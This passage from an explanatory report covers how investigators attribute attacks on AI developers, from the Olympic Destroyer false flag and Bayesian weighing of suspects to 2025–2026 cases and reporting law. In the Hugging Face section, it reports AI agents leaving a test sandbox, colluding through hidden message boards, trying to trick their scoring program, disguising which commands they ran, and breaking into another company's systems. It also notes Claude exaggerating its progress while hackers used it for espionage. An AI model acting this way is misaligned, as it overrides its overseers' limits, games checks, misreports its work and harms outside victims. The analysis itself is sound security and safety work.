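Talos, the security research group at the American company Cisco, compared these clues. One file name resembled a name used by Bluenoroff, an offshoot of the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. The function that destroyed files also worked like Bluenoroff's, wiping only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Another security firm found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by APT3, and that one function had previously appeared only in APT10's malware. Both groups are linked to China. The malware also stole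 passwords and spread in much the same way as NotPetya, malware that had caused enormous damage the year before.

Most of these clues were weak. The Bluenoroff file names and wiping method were already public, so anyone could have copied them. The APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Talos concluded that investigators could not identify the attacker from the code alone. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, also declined to name a culprit. It warned that the mixture of clues might be a false flag, evidence planted to make the attack look like someone else's work.

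The best clue against North Korea was the Rich header, a hidden record that few people ever look at. Microsoft's programming tools add it to the programs they build, and it lists which versions of the tools produced a program and how many pieces each contributed. According to SecurityWeek, the header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from known Lazarus malware, and no other file in the database of the Russian security firm Kaspersky had it. Vitaly Kamluk, who was then at Kaspersky and later analysed fast16, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. He also said the attackers had counted on someone finding it and being unable to prove it was forged.

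Kaspersky's researchers proved that the header was forged. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that the header indicated a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, and referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. The attackers must have copied the header from a Lazarus file.

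The researchers also found a second copy of the malware with a genuine header. According to its timestamp, someone built it at 10:42 on the day of the attack, after the malware had hit hotels in Pyeongchang at about 9:00. This version shut computers down without the usual one-hour delay. The researchers think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the false header. The timestamp could be false, but the mismatch between the header and the code does not depend on it.

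Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not show who had planted it. In October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, the hacking unit known as Sandworm. Prosecutors accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and said the attack was retaliation for a ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment also alleges that the attackers wrote their code to look like Lazarus's. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) names the same unit and says it posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

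Both governments also blame this unit for NotPetya, so the similarities Talos noticed between NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer were probably a real clue, though Talos thought some of them were likely planted to mislead. Investigators who know about false flags can therefore make the opposite mistake and dismiss real evidence as planted. Outsiders can check Kaspersky's proof of the forgery, but the UK statement names the culprit without giving its evidence.

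### Weighing several suspects

Bayes' rule, which gave the probability of sabotage in the earlier example, can also compare suspects. For suspect A,

P(A given the evidence) = P(A) × P(evidence if A did it) / total,

where the total adds up the same product for every suspect.

Suppose a developer has established that someone sabotaged its model. Based on motive and past behaviour, its investigators give hacking group A a 50% chance of being responsible, group B 30%, and everyone else, including insiders, 20%. They then find a tool linked to A. The figures in the table are invented. The last column assumes that B can imitate A's tool as easily as A can use it, so both groups would leave it 40% of the time.

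| Suspect | Starting probability | Chance of leaving this tool | Product | Probability afterwards | If B can imitate A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.200 | 85% | 62% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.030 | 13% | 37% |
| Others | 20% | 2% | 0.004 | 2% | 1% |

The tool seems to implicate A fairly clearly, but only if B is unlikely to have copied it. If B is a good imitator, the tool mostly rules out the other suspects and doesn't help distinguish A from B. If B is as likely to fake each clue as A is to leave it, no number of similar clues can raise the probability that A is responsible above 50/(50 + 30), or 62.5%.

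Evidence that is hard to fake makes a much bigger difference. Suppose an intelligence service intercepts a message in which members of A discuss the developer's training cluster. If investigators would obtain such a message 20% of the time when A was guilty and 1% of the time otherwise, the probability that A is guilty rises from 62% to 97%, even if B is good at imitating A.

The starting figures matter most when the other evidence is weak. If B is a good imitator and the investigators begin with 30% for A and 50% for B, finding the same tool raises A's probability to only 37%. Prejudice can affect such judgements, as Rid and Buchanan show with a hypothetical example. If Saudi investigators traced an attack on the state oil company to Shia activists in Saudi Arabia, they might assume without enough evidence that Iran had directed them. An AI company could make the same mistake with a Chinese-born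 employee. It should base its starting figures on access, motive and past conduct, and record them before it sees the new evidence.

A suspect's reputation can also affect what other attackers do. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* uses game theory to study a victim who sees unreliable signs of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. In its model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects the others less, so they become more aggressive too. Co-author Sandeep Baliga explains in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* that if the United States is ready to blame Russia for everything, China or even France can attack at little risk. In the example above, raising A's starting probability to 70%, with B at 20% and the others at 10%, would cut B's final share of the suspicion from 37% to 22%.

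### Does attribution get easier as the stakes rise?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attackers who attempt serious damage, on the scale of Stuxnet, are easier to identify than those who cause minor trouble. Seriously damaging a well-defended target takes long preparation and repeated contact with it, which leave more traces, and a victim who has suffered serious harm will spend more on finding the culprit.

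Rid and Buchanan also expect governments to invest more in attribution when the damage is greater, but they point out that more skilled attackers hide their traces better and that leaders in a crisis may have to decide before investigators have finished.

Healey (2026) reviews Lindsay's later book, *Age of Deception*, in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*. Healey accepts Lindsay's conclusions about sophisticated operations against the best-defended targets but thinks Lindsay extends them too far. Healey's counterexamples include Scattered Spider, a group of mostly teenagers and people in their early twenties who used only modestly sophisticated methods to get into well-defended organisations repeatedly, including Microsoft and large casinos. An attack can therefore have high stakes for the victim without being complex enough to leave many traces. Planting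 250 documents on public websites is much less work than building Stuxnet, although getting them past a developer's filters may not be.

Lindsay's argument also assumes that the victim knows how much is at stake. Rid and Buchanan observe that a company may never pay for an investigation if it sees no obvious damage. A saboteur who makes a model slightly worse than forecast may do tens of millions of dollars in damage without anyone looking for a culprit. High stakes therefore help with attribution only after someone has discovered the sabotage.

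The record since 2014 partly supports Lindsay. Egloff says in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and, contrary to the usual belief, have attributed much of the significant activity. This claim can only cover attacks that somebody discovered.

Better attribution doesn't always deter attackers either. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* argues that a government can weaken deterrence by detecting more attacks it can't attribute, because it becomes less sure whom to punish and so less willing to retaliate. This argument applies to threats of punishment and gives a developer no reason to detect fewer attacks.

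### What makes attacks on AI harder to trace

Someone who posts poisoned text on a public website never logs in to the developer's systems, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that the poison leaves no obvious traces in the finished model. The provenance record can lead investigators to the web page, but the author may have used a throwaway account, and the page may be a copy of something first posted elsewhere. The website's owner may still have better evidence, such as the poster's network address.

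Evidence of who planted malicious text in training data will often be gone by the time anyone looks for it. Suppose an attacker posts the text on a website in January, the developer trains on it in the summer and releases the model in September, and the harm is discovered the following June. If the website deletes its connection logs after 90 days, they will have been gone for more than a year by then. Victims of ordinary intrusions usually find out sooner. According to Healey, they discovered 61.6% of incidents within 30 days in 2025, compared with 31% in 2018.

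Sabotage by insiders is hard to attribute because even a complete log may show only an engineer making a change she had permission to make. Investigators can check whether she or someone else was using her account by comparing the login with building-access records, the device she normally uses and the reason she gave for the change. If she was on a flight without internet access at the time, someone else probably used her account. If she was at her desk, malware on her laptop could still have made the change. Investigators usually need the police to find out whether anyone paid her.

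AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may also remove many of the habits that investigators use to recognise operators. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that AI replaces personal coding styles, turns of phrase and routines with standardised ones, so that a state, its proxy and a criminal gang using the same tools look alike. It offers no test of this claim, but the reasoning is plausible, because an agent can work through the night and write comments in any language. Agents may also make false flags easier, because an attacker can tell one to imitate another group's published code. In the example with two suspects, that would raise the chance that B leaves A's tool from 10% towards 40%.

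When AI agents carry out sabotage, the style of the attack may reveal less about who is responsible, but someone still chooses the target, pays for the computing and benefits from the damage. Investigators may therefore have to rely more on targets, money and intelligence sources, and less on style.

### What makes some attacks on AI easier to trace

*Deception after the erosion of secrecy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that real events leave consistent signs in many independent places, and that the effort of keeping a false story consistent grows faster than the effort of checking it. Olympic Destroyer fits this argument, since its false header contradicted the code around it. But the argument requires several independent sources, which a single anonymous post doesn't provide.

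A complex attack gives investigators more evidence to compare. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to get its trigger into the model's input. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, Chinese intelligence could have its agents inside Western companies insert a secret phrase into those companies' files. Each insertion would leave another trace, often on the systems of a victim with good logs, and the choice of victims would suggest who stood to gain. An attacker who only wants to make a model worse at everything needs no trigger, and so avoids this risk.

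Interference during training can be easier to date than poisoned web text. In the earlier example of a 90-day run with a checkpoint every 250 steps, each stretch between checkpoints lasted 72 minutes. If replays show which stretch the interference began in, investigators can list the accounts and machines active during it, which may be only a handful. An attacker who planted code to take effect later would not be on the list.

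An AI agent's logs can be far more complete than the traces left by a person. A company that runs the agent as a service may have every instruction the attacker gave and every command the agent issued. Such records let Anthropic report that hackers it linked to China had presented their requests to Claude as a routine security audit, and that Claude had carried out up to 90% of the campaign. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that Claude sometimes exaggerated its progress, so investigators need to check an agent's log against the victim's systems. The account holder's name may also be false, and an attacker who runs an openly published model on private servers leaves no log with any outside company.

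### Stating the finding

A useful finding gives both the probability that its conclusion is correct and a level of confidence, which reflects how strong the evidence for that probability is. The UK government did this in 2020, when it said "with high confidence" that the Russian unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for a list of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. In the example with two suspects, an investigator might reasonably report an 85% probability that A was responsible, but with low confidence, because the probability falls to 62% if B is a good imitator.

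Investigators should also state their confidence in each link separately. Talos had only moderate confidence that the malware it was analysing was the malware used against the Olympics, and who had written it was a further question. A developer might report that it is nearly certain which account changed a setting, fairly sure that a thief was using the account, and unable to say whether the thief worked for a state. The developer should also say what evidence would change its conclusions.

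Someone other than the original investigators should then review the finding. Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior people look for unsupported assumptions and other explanations, and that a separate team repeat the whole analysis if the stakes are high enough. The reviewers will be more useful if they see the evidence before the first team's conclusion. At least one of them should come from outside the company, because the company may find it less embarrassing to blame a foreign intelligence service than one of its own employees or a badly protected password. Anyone who administered the affected systems is a possible suspect and should not be a reviewer.

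Rid and Buchanan think publishing the evidence makes an accusation more credible, lets other researchers improve the analysis and helps other potential victims defend themselves. But it also warns the attacker. In February 2014, Kaspersky described a Spanish-language spying operation called Careto, and the operators dismantled it within an hour. A developer should therefore copy its evidence and close off the attacker's access before publishing.

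### How much proof is enough

A company can suspend an account on modest suspicion and replace a supplier without proving that the supplier did anything wrong. It needs much better evidence before it dismisses an employee or publicly accuses a competitor, because a mistake could ruin an innocent person or lead to a lawsuit.

An intelligence service has to give leaders its best estimate in time for their decision. It can use secret sources to do so, but may then be unable to explain its reasoning in public. Talos observes that the organisations with the most useful evidence may be the least willing to share it, since doing so could expose how they got it. In a 2012 speech, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, Iran's growing cyber activity. The press took this as an accusation, but he gave no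 evidence of a connection. Allies deciding whether to support a response will usually want more than a hint. Identifying the hackers may also not be enough to hold a state legally responsible, because the unlawful act must be attributable to the state, as Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*.

A criminal court needs evidence that the defence can challenge, and it has to establish what a particular person did. American investigators worked for more than two years on the case against the six Russian officers, with help from several governments and from companies including Google and Cisco. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the officers were presumed innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. A probability of 85% might justify warning an ally about group A, but if courts convicted people on that basis, about 15 in every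 100 would be innocent. The figure also applies to the group, so it doesn't show that any one member took part.

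## Attribution in cases from 2025 and 2026

All but one of the main attribution cases involving AI companies in 2025 and 2026 concerned espionage, the copying of models through distillation, or attempts to get data out of government websites. The exception was an accident during a company's own tests. None is proven sabotage of one company ordered by a rival, but they show how investigators identify a source when AI systems do much of the work. Each case raises the same questions about who noticed the activity, what evidence they published, who named the source and how confidently, and who else could check the attribution.

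### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 the hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, with help from language models that sort its security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly published model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.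 Developers preparing to respond to sabotage should have such a model ready.

At this point Hugging Face knew very little about the source of the attack, but it could tell that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, apparently using software built for security research. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not know which model powered the agents, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly published one without restrictions, but both suggestions turned out to be wrong. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

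On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI was finding out that same day whose agents were behind the breach.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The models left that environment, reached the internet, found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

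OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that it saw no connection with Hugging Face at that stage. Its investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on another company's storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to have them replaced.

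Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face also said its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

Each of these matches would have been weaker evidence alone. Some Hugging Face credentials were publicly exposed, so two unrelated intruders might have picked up the same ones. The server name could have come from an OpenAI machine that an outsider had hijacked. But the storage account appeared in both companies' investigations, and OpenAI's records showed its own agents using it. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were likely responsible and told Hugging Face. In a public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it now knew its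 models had driven the incident.

OpenAI might have found out sooner. On 27 June a security tool had detected agents probing its research network. Staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym test too, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. An AI developer that learns of an attack elsewhere should therefore check its own agents' activity as well as its losses.

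### An attack that nobody ordered

Each agent was told to break into a particular test program using one specified flaw. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). An agent with an impossible task can still try to cheat, and the model that did most of the damage had been trained in ways that encouraged persistence and cooperation with other agents.

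OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared ideas for tricking the program that scored their answers. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful information about the test, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and at least one called it malicious and refused to take part.

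The attack did not require anyone to choose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI set the goal, and the agents pursued it in a way the company had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Attribution usually traces an attack from machines to operators to a sponsor. Here the machines and the agents were OpenAI's, but no sponsor had ordered the attack. The company may still have been negligent or legally liable, since it had weakened the safeguards and its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

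An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could easily have identified the right company but misjudged its intentions. The intruder had used a server belonging to a leading AI company and had downloaded four private code repositories, which looks like industrial espionage.

Accounts of the agents' motive differed even after OpenAI had identified them as its own. In its July statement, OpenAI said that they were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the program would check how they had done so.

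### Who could check OpenAI's account

Hugging Face's log recorded only what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also had each agent's instructions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, so OpenAI could establish that the agents had not been assigned to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's admission is also credible because it was embarrassing. The company had much less reason to be frank about how far the damage went or how well it had responded, so outside checks matter more on those points.

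On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, published their own 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI and questioned nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

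OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The team then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

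OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing its questions and dates, and nearly all the transcripts the team read came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public, though the team stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists what the investigation left out, including the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two reports are therefore independent on some points, such as how the agents cooperated, but the team's investigation does not corroborate OpenAI's account of the damage to its own systems.

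The records may be incomplete or partly inaccurate. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this trick. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. The agents could have altered some of them, although Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely.

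The team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the text, because there was too much for three people. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but admit they might have missed it. These weaknesses make finer details, such as how many agents joined and why, less certain, but they hardly affect the identification of OpenAI, which also rests on what Hugging Face found in its own systems.

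Some readers thought the arrangement too restrictive. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The commenter suggested that legislators consider requiring such access after sufficiently serious incidents. The criticism seems fair. Once a company has admitted responsibility, outsiders most need to examine what it did before and after the attack, which OpenAI had excluded.

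### Anthropic and GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had noticed suspicious use of the model in mid-September. It assessed with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

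Anthropic's records of the hackers' instructions and Claude's commands are strong evidence that the campaign took place and that Claude did much of the work, but weaker evidence of who sponsored it. The hackers lied to Claude about their purpose, so they were unlikely to tell it who employed them. Anthropic must have had other reasons for blaming the Chinese state, but it did not give them in its public report.

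Several security experts complained about this. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont, for example, criticised the complete absence of indicators of compromise, the network addresses, domain names and file hashes that other organisations can use to search their own logs for the same intruder. Other analysts could also have used them to compare the hackers' servers with those of known Chinese groups. Some critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising, because the report also promoted Claude as a tool for defence.

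Anthropic also soon corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error does not affect the attribution, but it matters more when readers cannot verify the rest of a report.

A company can have good reasons for keeping such details secret. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may have seen more than the public. Outsiders can reasonably accept that the campaign happened while treating Chinese state sponsorship as Anthropic's judgement, which they can't test.

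### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

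Shared payments and timing suggest that one operator controlled many accounts, but not that the operator worked for DeepSeek. To establish that link, Anthropic needed further evidence, such as an address or payment belonging to the company. It did not publish the underlying data. Reports from other platforms are useful if those platforms reached their conclusions separately, but much less so if Anthropic first told them whom it suspected.

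The accounts also make it hard to trace a customer. According to Just Security, one network of intermediaries managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The same article reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code for accessing American models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry considered them without factual or legal basis.

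OpenAI was more cautious when it accused people connected with Moonshot on 30 September. It had found a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, the working a model produces before its answer, which OpenAI normally encrypts. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw about 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users, and it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity came from a single actor and attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot.

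OpenAI had good reason to limit its claim. An average of four requests per user looks fairly ordinary, so investigators had to group the accounts mainly by method. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers had tested a related technique on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, just as the campaign was starting. Users who share a method may therefore have no other connection.

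Outsiders cannot check even the narrower claim. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post cited no technical evidence for it, and the company refused to add any "for security reasons". According to Tom's Hardware, the post also omitted how many of the users had links to Moonshot and how often the extraction worked. A link between some users and Moonshot would not prove that the company's managers had ordered the campaign.

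Anthropic's findings make OpenAI's account more plausible. In a report the same month, Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had obtained Claude's reasoning by a similar method. If the two companies identified Moonshot independently, their accounts together make a stronger case than either does alone. But both compete with Moonshot, whose Kimi models are cheaper, and have an interest in portraying those models as copies. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation.

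### The attempts on a Canadian government website

Outside researchers have also tried to identify AI agents from traces on public websites. In September, six separate investigations found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed sites to exchange messages without permission, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). The activity resembled spam more than hacking. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 such sites.

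The investigators looked for messages posted at about the same time, similar usernames, and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman report that some traces led to addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other customers also use Azure, so these addresses support the other clues but prove little on their own. The investigators' totals differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim.

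On 30 September Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published two further findings with different levels of confidence. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed requests that agents had sent through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents made over 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including a simple, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Many matched a question about school counsellors and bullying in DeepSearchQA, Google's public benchmark. More than 10,000 requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those matched the same question.

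Transluce's second case involved 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June about Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained hacking attempts, which apparently failed. Like activity that Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI, the requests targeted an archive, sought obscure facts and probed for weaknesses. Cable and colleagues nevertheless said that they did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to the company.

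An example with invented numbers shows why that was sensible. Suppose that investigators start with a 60% probability that the agents were OpenAI's and 40% that they were somebody else's. OpenAI's agents use these tactics in 50% of such cases and other agents in 30%. Seeing the tactics raises the probability for OpenAI to

(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30) ≈ 71%.

If the investigators instead find a label that OpenAI's agents use in 20% of cases and others in 1%, the probability rises to 97%. The label appears less often but distinguishes the suspects much better, provided nobody copied it to frame OpenAI. Tactics alone are poor evidence because agents from different companies may discover the same ones. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

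OpenAI could have done more to settle whether the agents were its own. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* quotes the company as saying it was aware of reports that its models had tried to access public information on Canadian sites. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials, but it neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. A week earlier, Australia had said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, and OpenAI apologised. That incident makes OpenAI a more likely suspect in the Canadian case, but it is not itself evidence about the 899 requests.

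### Foreign influence campaigns and local opposition

Foreign governments can also try to harm AI companies by turning the public against them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a covert network of social media accounts that posted, among other things, about data theft by ChatGPT. One of the accounts had also shared images that appeared in an earlier campaign of Chinese origin. OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to prove a connection, but thought it strengthened the impression of one. The company was right not to claim more, since anyone can copy an image from social media.

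Claims that China is behind American opposition to data centres require care. Fake accounts that post about a local dispute may show that somebody is trying to influence it, but to show that a foreign state created the opposition, an investigator would need evidence such as payments or instructions to the organisers from before the protests began. Residents have their own reasons to object, including electricity bills, water use and noise, and their objections can be sincere even if foreign accounts repeat them.

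### What made the attributions more or less convincing

| Case | Who noticed | What they published | Who named the source, and how confidently | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Timelines, technical details, agents' messages | OpenAI named itself, first as likely and then as certain | Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood in part |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Methods, but no technical indicators | Anthropic, with high confidence | Possibly victims and authorities |
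| Distillation of Claude, February 2026 | Anthropic | Amount of traffic and kinds of evidence | Anthropic, with high confidence | Other platforms in part |
| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning | OpenAI | Dates and numbers of requests | OpenAI, for a core cluster only | Nobody in public |
| Library and Archives Canada | Transluce | Analysis of archived requests | Nobody confidently | Researchers using the archive, and OpenAI from its own logs |

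Outsiders could not always check a firm attribution. Anthropic claimed high confidence twice but kept most of its evidence private. Transluce worked from a public archive and declined to name OpenAI confidently in the Canadian case. A reader who goes by stated confidence alone would trust Anthropic more, although other researchers can check Transluce's work for mistakes. Anthropic may well have the better evidence, since it can see its customers' accounts and Transluce can't.

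The attribution in the Hugging Face case is the most convincing because two companies with separate records found the same storage account, and because the company that named the source named itself. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain from being believed when they accuse a Chinese competitor. Their accusations may still be true, but this is a good reason to ask for evidence that someone else holds.

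OpenAI linked only a core cluster of users to Moonshot, which is easier to believe than a claim about all 4,000 would have been. With that many users and a method known to others, some were quite likely unconnected to the company. OpenAI's claim could still be true even if many users outside the cluster were unconnected. But without knowing the cluster's size, nobody can tell how much of the campaign Moonshot might be responsible for.

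A developer that suspects sabotage by a rival will usually be in Hugging Face's position on 16 July, with a detailed log of the attack but no knowledge of who was behind it. OpenAI then came forward because it had found the credentials and wanted them replaced. A rival that had ordered the attack would keep quiet and might delete its records, so the victim would have to look for evidence elsewhere, for example at the cloud providers, storage services and model suppliers that the attacker had used. The victim should ask them to preserve their logs as soon as it finds the intrusion.

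## What the developer can and must do in law

A developer that suspects sabotage has to make its first legal decisions before it knows whether anyone attacked it. Some reporting deadlines start running in the first hours, and evidence it loses in the first week may be missing from a trial years later.

### Evidence, lawyers and the police

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American courts require it to keep the relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic records, a judge can tell the jury to assume that they would have hurt its case. The duty also applies to victims, so a developer that hopes to sue must stop routinely deleting checkpoints, logs and staff messages. For each copy, it should record who made it, when, and the file's hash, so that a witness can later show that nobody has altered it.

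WilmerHale advises data centre operators to involve lawyers promptly. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends assessing an incident through an internal investigation covered by legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and hiring investigators through a law firm doesn't guarantee that their work is privileged. After a 2019 data theft, a federal court ordered Capital One to give an investigation report to the customers suing it. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report from the security firm Mandiant, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report anyway. Some companies therefore commission one report for the engineers who repair the system and another for the lawyers.

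The police have legal powers that the developer lacks. American investigators can require an email or cloud provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order, whereas the developer can only ask the provider to preserve them. Even after filing a lawsuit, the developer can generally force a provider to name an account holder but not to hand over the contents of messages. A developer that involves the police loses some control, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and may want the company to keep quiet in the meantime.

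### Who has to report, and when

No general American law requires a company to report that someone has sabotaged its AI model. Several narrower rules may apply.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it | Serious security breach, among others | 5 days for a breach, 2 to 15 for other incidents | Yes, but voluntary |
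| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data centre providers, energy companies and others | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since January 2026 |
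| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Most larger companies in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | No |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Material cyber incident | Four business days after judging it material | Yes |
| US defence contract rules | Contractors holding protected defence information | Cyber incident affecting it | 72 hours | Yes |

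The two state AI laws would not cover most sabotage. Under California's SB 53, tampering with a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, from a few listed causes. A rival that quietly made a model worse would trigger neither provision. But SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, and the state can penalise them for misleading statements about that protection.

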